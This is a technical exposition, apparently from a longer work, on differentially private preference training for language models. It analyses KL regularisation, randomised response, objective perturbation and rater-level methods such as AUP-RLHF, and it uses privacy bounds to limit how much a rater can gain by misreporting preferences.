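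KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)),

where the sum runs over all possible responses a. The divergence is zero if the two policies give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise.

Let r̂(a) be the estimated reward of response a to that prompt. The developer chooses π to maximise

Σ π(a) r̂(a) − KL(π, π₀)/η,

where a larger η means a weaker penalty. The solution is

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(ηr̂(a))/Z,

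where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, substitute the formula for π* into KL(π, π*) and rearrange. The quantity to be maximised then equals (ln Z)/η − KL(π, π*)/η for every policy π. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is greatest when π = π*.

This formula has the same form as the exponential mechanism. It becomes exactly the rule for drawing a policy if the options are N policies instead of responses, π₀ gives each policy probability 1/N, r̂ is the score q, and η is εk/2. The KL penalty can therefore supply the kind of randomness that privacy requires, without added noise.

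The formula also bounds the expected loss. Since Z is at least π₀(a) exp(ηr̂(a)) for the response a with the highest estimated reward, the average estimated reward under π* is at most ln(1/π₀(a))/η below that maximum. For the draw from a list, the expected welfare loss is therefore at most (2/(kε)) ln N, or 0.09 in the example with 100 policies. Nissim and colleagues derive a looser bound, which is 0.34 for the same numbers.

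### How far one rater can change one response

Let Δ be the largest change that one rater's data can make to the estimated reward of any response. If she changes her data, each response's weight π₀(a) exp(ηr̂(a)) changes by a factor of at most e^(ηΔ) in either direction, and so does the normalizing constant Z. The probability of each response therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(2ηΔ), so sampling a single response is 2ηΔ-differentially private.

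Suppose Δ = 0.01 and η = 5. If one response's reward is higher than another's by 1, its odds relative to the other are about 148 times what they were under the reference policy, so the reward model has a strong influence. Yet a single response has ε = 2 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.1, so by the argument about odds, the rater can change the probability of any set of responses by at most 0.025.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, prove the first of these results for any reference policy. They then bound the sensitivity of the reward estimate, using a linear reward, the BTL model and a reward model fitted by maximum likelihood. Under label privacy, with the prompt fixed, they show that a sampled response is ε-private, with ε at most proportional to

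ηd(1 + e^(2B))/(km).

As before, θ has length at most B; the feature vectors have length at most 1. In their notation η is the weight on the KL penalty, so it appears in the denominator.

The result assumes that the dataset covers every direction in the d-dimensional space of features. For each direction, the amount of data from pairs of responses that differ in that direction must grow at least in proportion to km/d. Suppose the features are length and politeness, and only one pair differs in politeness. One answer then determines the weight on politeness in the reward model, however many comparisons raters make about length. Under label privacy, the developer can check coverage before collecting any answers, because coverage depends only on the prompts and responses.

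Their proof shows how coverage limits sensitivity. At the maximum-likelihood θ, the slope of the log-likelihood is zero. Changing one label changes that slope by a limited amount, and the fitted θ moves to where the slope is zero again. If the log-likelihood curves sharply in every direction, θ moves only a short distance. Coverage provides this curvature, but large differences in reward weaken it because the BTL probabilities level off near 0 and 1. That weakening produces the factor e^(2B) in the bound, which grows about 55-fold when B rises from 1 to 3.

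Zhang, Shi and colleagues protect a single label. Covering all m of a rater's labels multiplies ε by m, which cancels the m in the bound's denominator. The bound for a whole rater is therefore proportional to ηd(1 + e^(2B))/k. Recruiting more raters lowers this bound, but asking each rater for more comparisons does not.

### Gains average out while privacy losses add up

The paper by Zhang, Shi and colleagues is about confidentiality, and its guarantee covers one response, but a deployed model gives millions. They note that the ε values of separate responses add up, so a hundred responses at ε = 0.1 bring the total to 10. Someone with unlimited samples from the policy could measure its response probabilities to any precision.

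The incentive guarantee does not weaken as the model answers more prompts, because a rater's utility is an average over prompts. If lying changes the probability of any set of responses to each prompt by at most τ, it raises her expected utility from each response by at most τ, and so raises the average by at most τ. With Δ = 0.01 and η = 5, she can gain at most 0.025 in total.

A policy can therefore give raters little reason to lie even if it does not keep their answers confidential. An observer can learn about one rater's answers by combining small traces from many responses, but the rater's average gain from lying does not grow with the number of responses. If a thousand responses are each better by 0.025, the average gain is still only 0.025.

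This argument fails if the rater's utility is not an average over separate responses. Suppose users ask a model the same question 10,000 times, and each time it recommends one of two products. By lying, a rater can raise the probability that it recommends the first product from 48.75 to 51.25 per cent. If her utility is the share of recommendations that the first product gets, she gains 0.025. Now suppose she cares only whether the first product gets more than half of the recommendations, perhaps because a newspaper will name the winner. Lying then raises her chance of success from about 0.6 per cent to about 99.4 per cent, a gain of almost 0.99.

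In a long conversation with a model, a rater's utility can also depend on several responses. If a rater values a ten-turn conversation as a whole, lying can change the probability of each outcome of the conversation by up to ten times the limit for one turn, or 0.25 in this example. A developer should therefore apply the limit to whatever a rater values as a unit, which could be hundreds of steps for a long automated task.

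Drawing a whole policy from a list avoids this problem. The developer makes the random choice once, and every later response is post-processing, so the cap covers any utility that depends on the chosen policy, including one based on who wins a contest. The same is true of methods that add noise to the reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues describe a trade-off between adding noise, which worsens performance, and relying on KL regularisation, which leaves the algorithm unchanged but gives a weaker kind of privacy.

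### When the KL guarantee fails

The guarantee for each response requires the model to sample from π*. If it always gives the response with the highest probability, a tiny change in the estimated rewards can switch it from one response to another. Sampling several responses and keeping the best has a similar problem. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses a probability of one half each, and the developer draws four times and keeps the response with the higher estimated reward. The other response is kept only if all four draws produce it, which has a probability of about 6 per cent. A rater who can reverse a near-tie between the rewards can raise that probability to about 94 per cent, however small Δ is.

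A large η also weakens the guarantee. With Δ = 0.01, raising η from 5 to 50 raises ε for each response from 0.1 to 1 and the cap on the rater's gain from 0.025 to 0.24. At η = 500 the cap is 0.99. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model favour its most likely outputs, weakens the guarantee too. If the developer raises the probability of each complete response to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales, then η becomes η/T, so a temperature of 0.5 doubles ε. Language models usually apply temperature to one word fragment at a time, which is not exactly equivalent.

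Real training also only approximates π*, because nobody can compute Z over all possible responses. Zhang, Shi and colleagues show that if the trained policy gives every response a probability within a factor of e^(ε̂) of its probability under π*, ε rises by at most 2ε̂. This condition is demanding because it applies even to very rare responses.

The condition for honesty is weaker. By the identity used to derive π*, a policy that falls short of the maximum by γ has an average divergence KL(π, π*) of ηγ. Pinsker's inequality then implies that the probability of any set of responses differs from its probability under π* by at most √(ηγ/2) on average over prompts. If this holds whether or not the rater lies, imperfect training adds at most twice that amount to her possible gain. With η = 5 and γ = 0.001, this bound is 0.1, four times the original cap of 0.025. In the worst case, small training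 errors can therefore matter more than the privacy of π* itself.

The reward estimate may also be too sensitive to single answers for Δ to be small. Suppose 100 comparisons test a single feature, the responses in each pair differ by 1 in that feature, and every answer favours the response that has it. Maximum likelihood then gives the feature an infinite weight, because a larger weight always fits the data better. If one answer changes, the fitted weight falls to ln 99, or about 4.6, so a single answer can move the estimate by an infinite amount. Zhang, Shi and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the fitted θ has length at most B.

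A developer can limit Δ without that assumption by adding a penalty of (μ/2)‖θ‖² to the negative log-likelihood that training minimises, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. If feature vectors have length at most 1, changing one label changes the slope of this objective by at most 2, and the penalty makes its curvature at least μ in every direction. A rater with m comparisons can therefore move any estimated reward by at most 2m/μ. To get Δ = 0.01 when each rater makes 50 comparisons, the developer needs μ = 10,000. A penalty that large shrinks the estimated rewards towards zero, so the policy follows the raters' preferences less closely.

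These bounds apply to linear reward models. When a developer trains a whole neural network, the loss can have many minima, and a small change in the data may lead training to a different one. Retraining without a few raters would show how much those raters affect the result, but it would not establish Δ, which has to cover the most damaging answers any rater could give.

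## Adding noise while the reward model is trained

Adding noise while fitting the reward model avoids the weaknesses of relying on the KL penalty, because the post-processing property of differential privacy then makes the whole policy private. But the noise makes the reward model less accurate.

Theorists usually measure this loss of accuracy as the distance between the fitted parameter θ̂ and a true parameter θ*, which they assume all raters share. Without privacy, the smallest achievable distance is of order d/√(km), provided the comparisons cover all d features about equally. Quadrupling the number of comparisons therefore halves the error. "Of order" leaves out constants, which can be large. Chowdhury and colleagues' upper bounds contain the factor 2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B), about 405 for B = 3, when feature vectors have length at most 1. Such bounds show how the error changes with ε, k and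 m, but they don't predict its actual size well.

### Flipping each answer

Randomised response is the standard name for the local method above, in which a device flips each answer with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). The trainer knows ε and receives the prompts, the response pairs and the possibly flipped answers.

Fitting the BTL model to the flipped answers as if they were true would shrink the estimated rewards. At ε = 1, a true reward margin of 1 would be estimated as 0.43 and a margin of 3 as 0.89. No estimated margin could exceed ε, because the device never records one answer more than e^ε times as often as the other. The shrinkage is uneven, so it also distorts the features' relative weights.

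Chowdhury and colleagues correct for this by changing the loss. Let ℓ(θ; y) be the ordinary loss for an answer y, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the BTL model gives to y. Let q = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) be the chance that the device keeps an answer. For a recorded answer ỹ, the corrected loss is

q ℓ(θ; ỹ) − (1 − q) ℓ(θ; opposite of ỹ).

If the true answer is y, the recorded answer equals y with probability q and its opposite with probability 1 − q. Averaging over the two cases, the terms in the opposite answer cancel, which leaves

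[q² − (1 − q)²] ℓ(θ; y) = (2q − 1) ℓ(θ; y).

The corrected loss is therefore, on average, a scaled-down copy of the loss on the true answers, with its minimum in the same place. It is also convex for every ε, so a computer can find that minimum reliably.

The signal shrinks by the factor 2q − 1 while the randomness in each answer does not. The error in θ̂ consequently grows by

c = 1/(2q − 1) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).

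At ε = 1, c is about 2.2. At ε = 0.1, the device flips 47.5 per cent of answers and c is about 20, so equal accuracy requires about 20² = 400 times as many comparisons. That figure is exact for pairs on which raters split evenly, but it rises to about 510 for a pair with a reward margin of 1, because the flips add relatively more randomness to answers that were fairly predictable. If raters pick the best of K responses instead of the better of two, c becomes (e^ε + K − 1)/(e^ε − 1), or about 39 for four responses at ε = 0.1.

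No local method can do much better than randomised response. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that any estimator with ε-private labels in the local model has an error of at least order (d/√(km)) × (1 + 1/(e^ε − 1)). Randomised response is within a constant factor of this limit if the rewards are bounded, since c equals 1 + 2/(e^ε − 1).

The trainer can also correct for the flips by computing the probability of each recorded answer, qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) where p is the BTL probability, and maximising the resulting likelihood. Chowdhury and colleagues could bound the error of this method only for ε above 2LB, where L is the maximum length of a feature vector, and they designed the corrected loss to cover stronger privacy. Weng, He and Zhou (2025) later proved in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* that maximising the likelihood also achieves a near-optimal rate at every ε. However,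 their result assumes that the trainer finds the exact maximum, which may be harder at small ε because the maximisation problem is not convex.

### One random term in the loss

If raters will let the trainer see their true answers, the trainer can add noise once instead of once per answer. Objective perturbation does this by minimising

(ordinary loss over all comparisons) + (β/2)‖θ‖² + ⟨w, θ⟩,

where β sets a penalty on long parameters and w is a list of d independent Gaussian random numbers. Chowdhury and colleagues give each number a standard deviation of L√(8 ln(2/δ) + 4ε)/ε, which makes the fitted θ̂ (ε, δ)-private for one label.

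It is easy to see why a linear term is enough. Let xᵢ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in comparison i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the rater picks the first and 0 otherwise. The BTL loss for that comparison can be written as

−ln σ(−⟨xᵢ, θ⟩) − yᵢ⟨xᵢ, θ⟩.

Each answer appears only in the second term, so the answers affect the loss over the whole dataset only through the sum S = Σ yᵢxᵢ. Changing one answer changes S by at most 2L, and subtracting the noise w from S hides a change of that size.

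Chowdhury and colleagues prove privacy only for the exact minimiser and suggest adding further noise if the developer stops training early. With a linear reward model and public prompts and responses, a simpler remedy is to compute S − w first, discard the answers, and fit θ from S − w alone. Fitting θ is then post-processing, so θ is private even if the trainer minimises the loss only roughly.

The advantage over randomised response grows with the amount of data. For example, with a single feature that differs by 1 in every pair, evenly split raters, L = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the standard deviation of w is about 78. With 10,000 comparisons, S has a standard deviation of about 50 because the raters' picks are random, so the added noise makes the error about 1.9 times as large. With a million comparisons, the standard deviation of S is 500, and the noise increases the error by only 1 per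 cent. Randomised response multiplies the error by 20 in both cases.

In general, under even coverage, the noise adds a term of order d√d/(εkm) to the error. This term is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, whereas the error from random picks falls only with the square root of that number. The best known lower bound for the added term is √d/(εkm), and Chowdhury and colleagues leave open the gap of a factor of d. In their simulations, with 1,000 to 10,000 artificial comparisons and up to ten features, objective perturbation was more accurate than randomised response and less accurate than a fit without privacy.

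These figures are for protecting a single comparison. A rater who changes all m of her answers can move S by 2Lm, so protecting all of her answers takes m times as much noise. With k raters, the added error is then of order d√d/(εk), and asking each rater more questions does not reduce it. If 20,000 raters supply 50 comparisons each in the example with a million comparisons, protecting every rater at ε = 0.1 makes the error about eight times as large as it is without privacy.

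### Why more answers can make the fit worse

Randomised response does worse still at the rater level. With an allowance of ε/m for each answer, Zhang and colleagues prove an error bound of order

(d/ε)√(m/k).

The error increases with m. The extra data from collecting m answers instead of one would reduce the error by a factor of √m, but the device must also flip each answer more often, which increases the error by a factor of m.

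With 1,000 raters and a total ε of 1 per rater, one flipped answer from each rater gives the accuracy of about 214 true answers. Ten from each give the accuracy of 25 true answers, and 50 from each, or 50,000 in all, give the accuracy of only five.

Dividing ε by m adds more noise than is needed to discourage lying. Suppose the developer only wants to keep the gain from lying below 0.46, the cap that ε = 1 provides. With 50 answers per rater, the device can meet that cap while keeping each answer with probability 0.544, because the combined effect of independently flipped answers grows with √m. The 50,000 answers are then worth about 380 true ones. Asking each rater for more answers adds little, because the device has to flip more often to meet the same cap. With 500 answers each, the whole dataset is still worth about 380 true ones.

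### Averaging each rater's gradients

To improve with m, a method has to use the fact that a rater's answers are more predictable together than individually. Zhang and colleagues build such a method, AUP-RLHF, on noisy gradient descent. Gradient descent fits θ in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the loss. The noisy version adds random numbers to each step. One step of AUP-RLHF works as follows.

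1. Draw a random batch of raters and compute, for each rater, the average gradient of the loss over all m of her comparisons.
2. Test whether at least four-fifths of the pairs of raters in the batch have average gradients within a distance r of each other. The test itself includes noise. If the batch fails, training stops.
3. For each rater, count how many of the batch lie within 2r of her. Drop her if the share is below one half, keep her if it is at least two-thirds, and otherwise keep her with a probability that rises between those limits.
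4. Average the gradients of the remaining raters, add Gaussian noise in proportion to r divided by the batch size, and move θ.

The output is the average of θ over all steps. The full algorithm splits the raters into groups, each about twice as large as the one before, and starts each group's training from the previous group's result.

The simpler alternative is to clip each rater's average gradient to a fixed maximum length C and add noise in proportion to C. AUP-RLHF needs less noise to hide a rater because, after outlier removal, she can move the batch average only by an amount proportional to r, which can be much smaller than C. If all raters share θ*, their answers to random comparisons differ only by chance, and the average of m gradients typically lies within a distance of order 1/√m of the common mean, so the developer can shrink r as m grows.

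The resulting error is of order d/√(km) + d√d/(εk√m), and both terms fall as raters answer more questions. Zhang and colleagues also show that any rater-level private method has an error of at least order d/√(km) + √d/(εk√m), so the privacy terms in the two bounds again differ by a factor of d.

The improvement with m holds for a fixed number of raters. If the total number of comparisons is fixed, more answers per rater means fewer raters, and each rater's answers are harder to hide. On a summarisation dataset with ε = 1, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the effective noise in AUP-RLHF rises from 0.37 with five comparisons per rater to 2.43 with fifty. A developer who can choose should therefore recruit more raters before asking each for more answers.

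Their theorem also requires far more computation than anyone would use. The number of steps is of order (km)², which is about 2.5 billion for 50,000 comparisons. A developer who makes only a few passes over the data keeps the privacy guarantee if the noise is calibrated to the number of steps, but the proven error rate no longer applies.

### From an inaccurate θ to a worse policy

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) shows how error in the estimated reward affects the policy, which is what matters to raters. Suppose feature vectors have length at most 1 and the developer picks the policy with the highest estimated reward. The error can raise the chosen policy's estimated average reward by at most ‖θ̂ − θ*‖ and lower the best policy's by at most the same amount. The chosen policy's true average reward is therefore at most 2‖θ̂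 − θ*‖ below the best.

This bound requires θ̂ to be accurate in every direction, including those that the comparisons hardly test. Zhou and colleagues therefore also analyse a pessimistic rule, which gives each policy the lowest reward consistent with the data, measured relative to a reference policy. This makes the developer less likely to favour responses whose high scores might be due to noise. The rule's loss depends on how well the data cover the responses that a good policy would give.

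A KL penalty makes the policy less sensitive to small errors in the reward. The previous section showed that a policy π falls short of the best penalised reward by KL(π, π*)/η. If π is optimal for r̂ instead of the true reward r, this shortfall is roughly η/2 times the variance of the error r̂ − r across responses, so halving the error cuts the shortfall to about a quarter.

In *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) use this curvature to improve the rates for randomised response. In the offline setting, where the developer collects all the comparisons before training, they fit the reward by maximum likelihood and apply pessimism. When the reward model is linear, the loss in penalised reward is at most of order ηdc²/(km). Without the penalty, the corresponding loss shrinks only as 1/√(km). The two rates measure different losses,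 so the first does not imply that the penalty makes raters better off. The penalty also does not remove the extra loss from flipping, since c² is still 400 at ε = 0.1.

In the online setting, the developer retrains as answers arrive. Each round, the system produces one response from its current best policy and another from a policy that favours responses whose rewards are still uncertain. A rater compares them, the device keeps or flips the answer, and the trainer updates the reward model. Wu and colleagues show that the exploring policy's total loss over T rounds grows only as c² ln T, so its average loss per round tends to zero. They add that the algorithm is often impossible to run in practice when there are many candidate reward functions, and they tested only the offline version.

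In the central model, privacy can add almost no error. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) adds noise to the gradients while fitting the reward model, but not in the policy stage. Making the policy stage private too would mean either splitting the data or using more of the privacy budget. It would also be harder, because a policy's gradients can be arbitrarily large when it gives a response a very low probability, whereas each comparison's gradient in a linear reward model has norm at most 2L.

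The method's loss is provably at most of order ηd/(km) + ηd/(ε²(km)²). The second term is the extra loss from privacy, and it is smaller than the first once km exceeds 1/ε². For ε = 0.1, that is only 100 comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. The lower bound has the same form when km is at least of order d/ε. With fewer comparisons, these bounds don't establish whether the method is the best possible.

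Cho and Sun also compared methods on artificial data with seven features, 1,000 comparisons and ε = 1. With a strong KL penalty (η = 0.5), their method lost 0.024 in penalised reward. A pipeline with noise in both stages lost 0.059, and a private version of direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a reward model, lost 0.270. But their method only matched private direct preference optimisation at η = 1, and was clearly worse at η = 2 with only 100 comparisons.

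The guarantee covers one comparison, including its prompt and responses. Covering all m comparisons from one rater requires replacing ε with ε/m, so with k raters the privacy term becomes ηd/(ε²k²). Privacy then adds little error only if k exceeds m/ε², which is about 5,000 raters for m = 50 and ε = 0.1.

The table lists these bounds without constants, logarithms or factors that depend on B. The bounds on errors in θ assume that coverage is even across features, and those on losses in penalised reward treat coverage as fixed.

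| Method | Unit protected | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Error in θ** | | | |
| No privacy | none | d/√(km) | d/√(km) |
| Randomised response | one label | cd/√(km) | (d/√(km))(1 + 1/(e^ε − 1)) |
| Objective perturbation | one label | d/√(km) + d√d/(εkm) | d/√(km) + √d/(εkm) |
| Randomised response at ε/m | all of a rater's labels | (d/ε)√(m/k) | d/√(km) + √d/(εk√m) |
| AUP-RLHF | all of a rater's labels | d/√(km) + d√d/(εk√m) | d/√(km) + √d/(εk√m) |
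| **Loss in penalised reward** | | | |
| Randomised response, offline | one label | ηdc²/(km) | ηd/((e^ε − 1)²km), for large km |
| Randomised response, online | one label | total over T rounds grows as ηc² ln T | none given |
| Private reward model only | one whole comparison | ηd/(km) + ηd/(ε²(km)²) | d/(km) + d/(ε²(km)²), for km above d/ε |

### Raters who skip the randomiser

Randomised response can run on the rater's own device, so that the developer never learns her true answer. But she can then bypass the randomisation and send whatever answer she likes. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) shows that this does much more damage than giving the device a false answer to randomise. Random flipping weakens the signal in the answers, so the trainer has to multiply every recorded answer by c to recover it, including any answer that was never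 randomised.

Suppose 100,000 raters each compare two responses at ε = 0.1, and exactly half prefer the first. The typical error from the flips is about three percentage points. If 5,000 raters who prefer the second response tell the device that they prefer the first, the developer's estimate rises from 50 to 55 per cent. If instead 5,000 raters who prefer the first response skip the device and send their answers directly, the share of recorded answers for the first response rises from 50 to about 52.4 per cent. The developer's correction turns this into an estimate of 97.5 per cent, even though these raters all reported their true preferences.

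The device's randomness limits how much a rater can gain by lying, so the limit does not apply to raters who skip the device. Reducing ε lowers the gain from lying to the device, but it makes this problem worse by raising c, which increases the influence of answers that bypass the device. Cheu and colleagues prove that any local method that collects one round of messages has a weakness of this kind, so a better correction formula would not remove it.

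The same gap appears in the theory of RLHF. Weng and colleagues show that if an adversary replaces a fraction α of the labels, the policy's loss rises by order α when the replacement happens before the randomiser is applied, and by order cα when it happens afterwards. With 1 per cent of labels replaced and ε = 0.1, c is about 20, so the loss rises by 0.01 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, ignoring constant factors. Zhou and colleagues had already found that corruption after the randomiser is the harder case for linear models.

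Cheu and colleagues recommend checking that devices randomise correctly, for instance with software that proves to the developer which program is running, or using cryptography to imitate the central model. It is easier for a developer who cares more about honesty than secrecy to flip answers randomly on its own server after the raters submit them. The incentive argument requires only that the rater cannot control or predict the flips. The problem does not arise with central noise because, as *SquareχPO* (2025) notes, labels can be corrupted only before the privacy step.

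### What the fit estimates when raters disagree

All the error rates above assume that every rater draws answers from the same θ*. If that were true, strategic raters would be of little concern, because they would all want the same policy. The privacy guarantees, and therefore the limits on how much a rater can gain by lying, hold without this assumption.

If each rater i has her own parameter θᵢ, a pooled fit with unlimited honest data still converges to a single θ. With only one pair of responses, this θ reproduces the average probability with which raters pick each response. With many pairs, the remaining mismatches cancel out along each feature. The fitted θ depends on which pairs the developer chose, and it gives more weight to raters who answer more comparisons.

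Fitting one reward model to pooled comparisons averages the raters' choice probabilities, not their rewards, so it can favour the answer with lower welfare. Suppose two raters prefer a terse answer by a margin of 2, and a third prefers a long one by 5. They pick the terse answer with probabilities of about 88, 88 and 1 per cent, which average 59 per cent. The pooled fit therefore gives the terse answer a margin of 0.36, and the policy is terse. But the true margins average one third in favour of the long answer, so the long answer has higher welfare. The third rater's strong preference counts for little more than a moderate one, because a probability cannot fall below zero. More data and less noise would make the developer more confident in the wrong policy.

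Disagreement also affects the choice between the two corrections for flipped answers. The corrected loss is a scaled copy of the ordinary loss however the true answers were produced, so it leads to the same pooled θ at every ε. The likelihood that includes the flips gives less weight to one-sided pairs as ε falls, so the θ it targets changes with ε when no single θ fits everyone.

Disagreement among raters undermines AUP-RLHF itself, because their average gradients settle on different values as they answer more questions. Suppose a batch contains two camps whose gradients are more than 2r apart, while raters within each camp are within r of each other. If the smaller camp has less than about 11 per cent of the raters, the batch passes the test and the algorithm drops that whole camp as outliers. If the smaller camp is larger than that, training tends to stop. The developer can avoid this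 by raising r, but then the noise no longer shrinks with m. The procedure cannot distinguish a minority with sincere but unusual preferences from a group of liars.

For welfare, the parameter to estimate is the raters' average, θ̄ = (θ₁ + … + θ_k)/k. Because rewards are linear, the reward under θ̄ is the average of all raters' rewards. Zhou and colleagues' argument then applies with θ̄ in place of θ*, so choosing the policy with the highest estimated reward loses at most ‖θ̂ − θ̄‖/B in welfare on the scale from 0 to 1.

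A developer could estimate θ̄ directly by fitting a separate parameter of length at most B to each rater's answers, averaging the k fits and adding noise. One rater can move the average by at most 2B/k, so the noise adds an error of order B√d/(εk), however many questions she answers. This calculation is not among the published results above, and it leaves out the error in the separate fits. A rater's answers to 50 comparisons are too few to determine a thousand weights, and averaging over raters does not remove the errors that all the fits share.

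## What private preference training has cost in language-model experiments

Cho and Sun tested their private reward model on artificial data and on Gemma-2B-IT, a small open language model from Google. They used 40,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, in which people compared replies for helpfulness and harmlessness, and set aside 8,000 of them for testing. They protected each comparison individually, with δ = 0.00001 and ε set to 0.5, 1 or 2.

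### A private reward model against private policies

The researchers left the language model unchanged and trained only a linear reward model on its final layer. They compared this with two methods that add noise while changing the policy. One was private direct preference optimisation (DPO). The other fitted a private reward model on half of the training pairs, then trained a private policy on the other half. They scored each method by how often it identified the response people preferred in a test pair, where guessing scores 50 per cent.

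| Correct choices on test pairs, per cent | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model only | 58.9 | 59.4 | 59.7 |
| Noise in both stages | 53.0 | 52.9 | 52.8 |
| Private DPO | 51.9 | 51.9 | 52.0 |

Differences in size and scoring complicate the comparison between the reward model and the policies. The reward model had 2,049 trainable parameters and the policies had 102,400, so noise could disturb the policies in far more directions. The reward model chose the response with the higher reward, while the policies chose the one they gave the higher total probability. Total probability tends to fall with every extra word, so that test favours short responses. Cho and Sun give no score for training without privacy, so the table can be used to rank private methods but not to measure how much privacy lowered their scores.

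Raising ε from 0.5 to 2 improved the reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, which Cho and Sun attribute to a limit on what a linear model can learn from fixed features. If they are right, a developer using this design could add more noise with little loss of accuracy, which would give annotators less reason to misreport their preferences. However, Cho and Sun did not test an ε below 0.5.

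They generated responses by having the unchanged model write several candidates and keeping the one that the private reward model scored highest. This step needs no further noise because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing. They illustrate the method with a single prompt, in which a user asks for a company founder's phone number. The selected response was an invented number with two or four candidates and a refusal with eight or more. One prompt can't establish how much the method improves responses in general.

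### When private training is worse than none

A developer can always deploy the reference policy, so a private policy is useful only if it improves on that. Cho and Sun counted how often private training failed this test, using artificial data rather than Gemma and repeating each experiment 30 times at ε = 1. A run failed if the new policy's average reward, minus its KL penalty, was below the reference policy's.

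| KL setting | Comparisons | Private reward model only | Noise in both stages | Private DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.5 | 100 | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| η = 0.5 | 1,000 | 7% | 47% | 100% |
| η = 1 | 100 | 97% | 97% | 90% |
| η = 1 | 1,000 | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| η = 2 | 100 | 80% | 77% | 30% |
| η = 2 | 1,000 | 0% | 10% | 0% |

With 100 comparisons, most private policies were worse than the reference. With 1,000, the private reward model rarely produced a worse policy, but private DPO still did every time under the strongest KL penalty (η = 0.5). Raters' welfare does not include the penalty, so some of these policies may have scored worse only because they moved too far from the reference, even though raters would have liked them better.

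The method with noise in both stages simplifies an earlier one that Fan Wu, Huseyin Inan and colleagues published in 2024 in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained privately at every stage of RLHF: the initial fine-tuning on example responses, the reward model and the policy. According to Cho and Sun, Wu and colleagues also limited policy training to one pass over each batch, because reusing a batch complicates the privacy accounting.

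### Protecting all of a rater's answers

Zhang and colleagues' AUP-RLHF experiments are more directly relevant to incentives, because their privacy guarantee covers all of one rater's labels. They used Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-2-7B at ε = 3 and ε = 8, with δ = 0.00001. In each case, they fitted the private reward model by training only the last layer of a separate, smaller language model.

The first task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Each of 2,500 raters gave ten comparisons, and a separate sentiment classifier scored the results. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, AUP-RLHF reached a higher reward than three other rater-level methods: flipping each answer, clipping each rater's average gradient, and scaling up an item-level guarantee. All the methods did better at ε = 8 than at ε = 3.

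The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, with 1,800 raters and 50 comparisons per rater. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with those of the model before preference training. At ε = 3, every private method won less than half the time on both models, so by GPT-4's judgement, skipping preference training would have given better summaries. AUP-RLHF's win rate on Gemma-2-2B rose from 39 per cent at ε = 3 to 63 per cent at ε = 8.

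AUP-RLHF's advantage also depends on a large ε. With 50 comparisons per rater on the summarisation data, its effective noise at ε = 8 is 0.19, against 0.75 for clipping each rater's average gradient. At ε = 3 the figures are 0.46 and 1.18. At ε = 1 the two methods are almost equal, although with only five comparisons per rater, removing outliers still cuts the noise by about two-thirds.

### Larger models and other designs

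In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested their method, PrivDPO, on Llama, Pythia and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. PrivDPO protects one preference label at a time. They report that it outperformed the other private methods they tried on three benchmarks, and that it can train a 32-billion-parameter model without a notable loss of quality.

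PrivDPO exploits a simple feature of DPO. Each comparison moves the model's parameters along a line that depends only on the prompt and the two responses. The label decides the direction along that line and how far the parameters move. If the true label calls for a step of size ψ, between 0 and 1, the opposite label calls for a step of ψ − 1. PrivDPO takes a step of

ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1) with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), and
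ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1) otherwise.

The average step is exactly ψ. At ε = 1, a true step of 0.5 becomes 1.08 about 73 per cent of the time and −1.08 otherwise.

Jiang and colleagues present this as an alternative to flipping labels, which they say biases training. But the two possible steps are the same as those from flipping the label with probability 1/(e^ε + 1) and then applying a rescaled version of Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss to DPO. Flipping labels biases training only if the trainer doesn't correct for the flips. PrivDPO therefore shows that corrected randomised response can work on large models, and the same limits on a rater's gain apply to it. At ε = 1, a rater who reverses ten answers can change the probability of any outcome by at most 0.87.

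*Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) compares optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter updates, for privately training models including an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA. Performance improved most as ε rose from 2 to 4 and changed little beyond that. Optimisers that adapt the size of each update worked better with a small ε than plain noisy gradient descent.

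*PrivMedChat* (2026) uses differentially private training on medical dialogues at every stage. It cannot rely on post-processing to protect the policy, because policy training draws its prompts from the same private dialogues as the reward model. Each component has its own privacy budget, so someone whose dialogues are used in all of them could have a total privacy loss as high as the sum of those budgets. The paper builds its preference pairs automatically by ranking physicians' answers above non-expert ones, so there are no raters who could misreport their preferences.

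In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) kept 85 to 90 per cent of the gain from non-private training on two mathematics benchmarks at ε = 8. However, a program checks the answers in this setup, and the privacy guarantee protects training problems, not raters.

### What these settings allow a liar to gain

The table converts the reported values of ε into caps on a rater's gain from lying. For guarantees that cover one comparison, the last column multiplies ε by ten. All the caps are valid only if ε covers replacing an answer, not just adding or removing one.

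| Experiment | Protected unit | ε | Cap, one comparison per rater | Cap, ten comparisons per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Sun | one comparison | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.987 |
| Cho and Sun | one comparison | 1 | 0.46 | above 0.999 |
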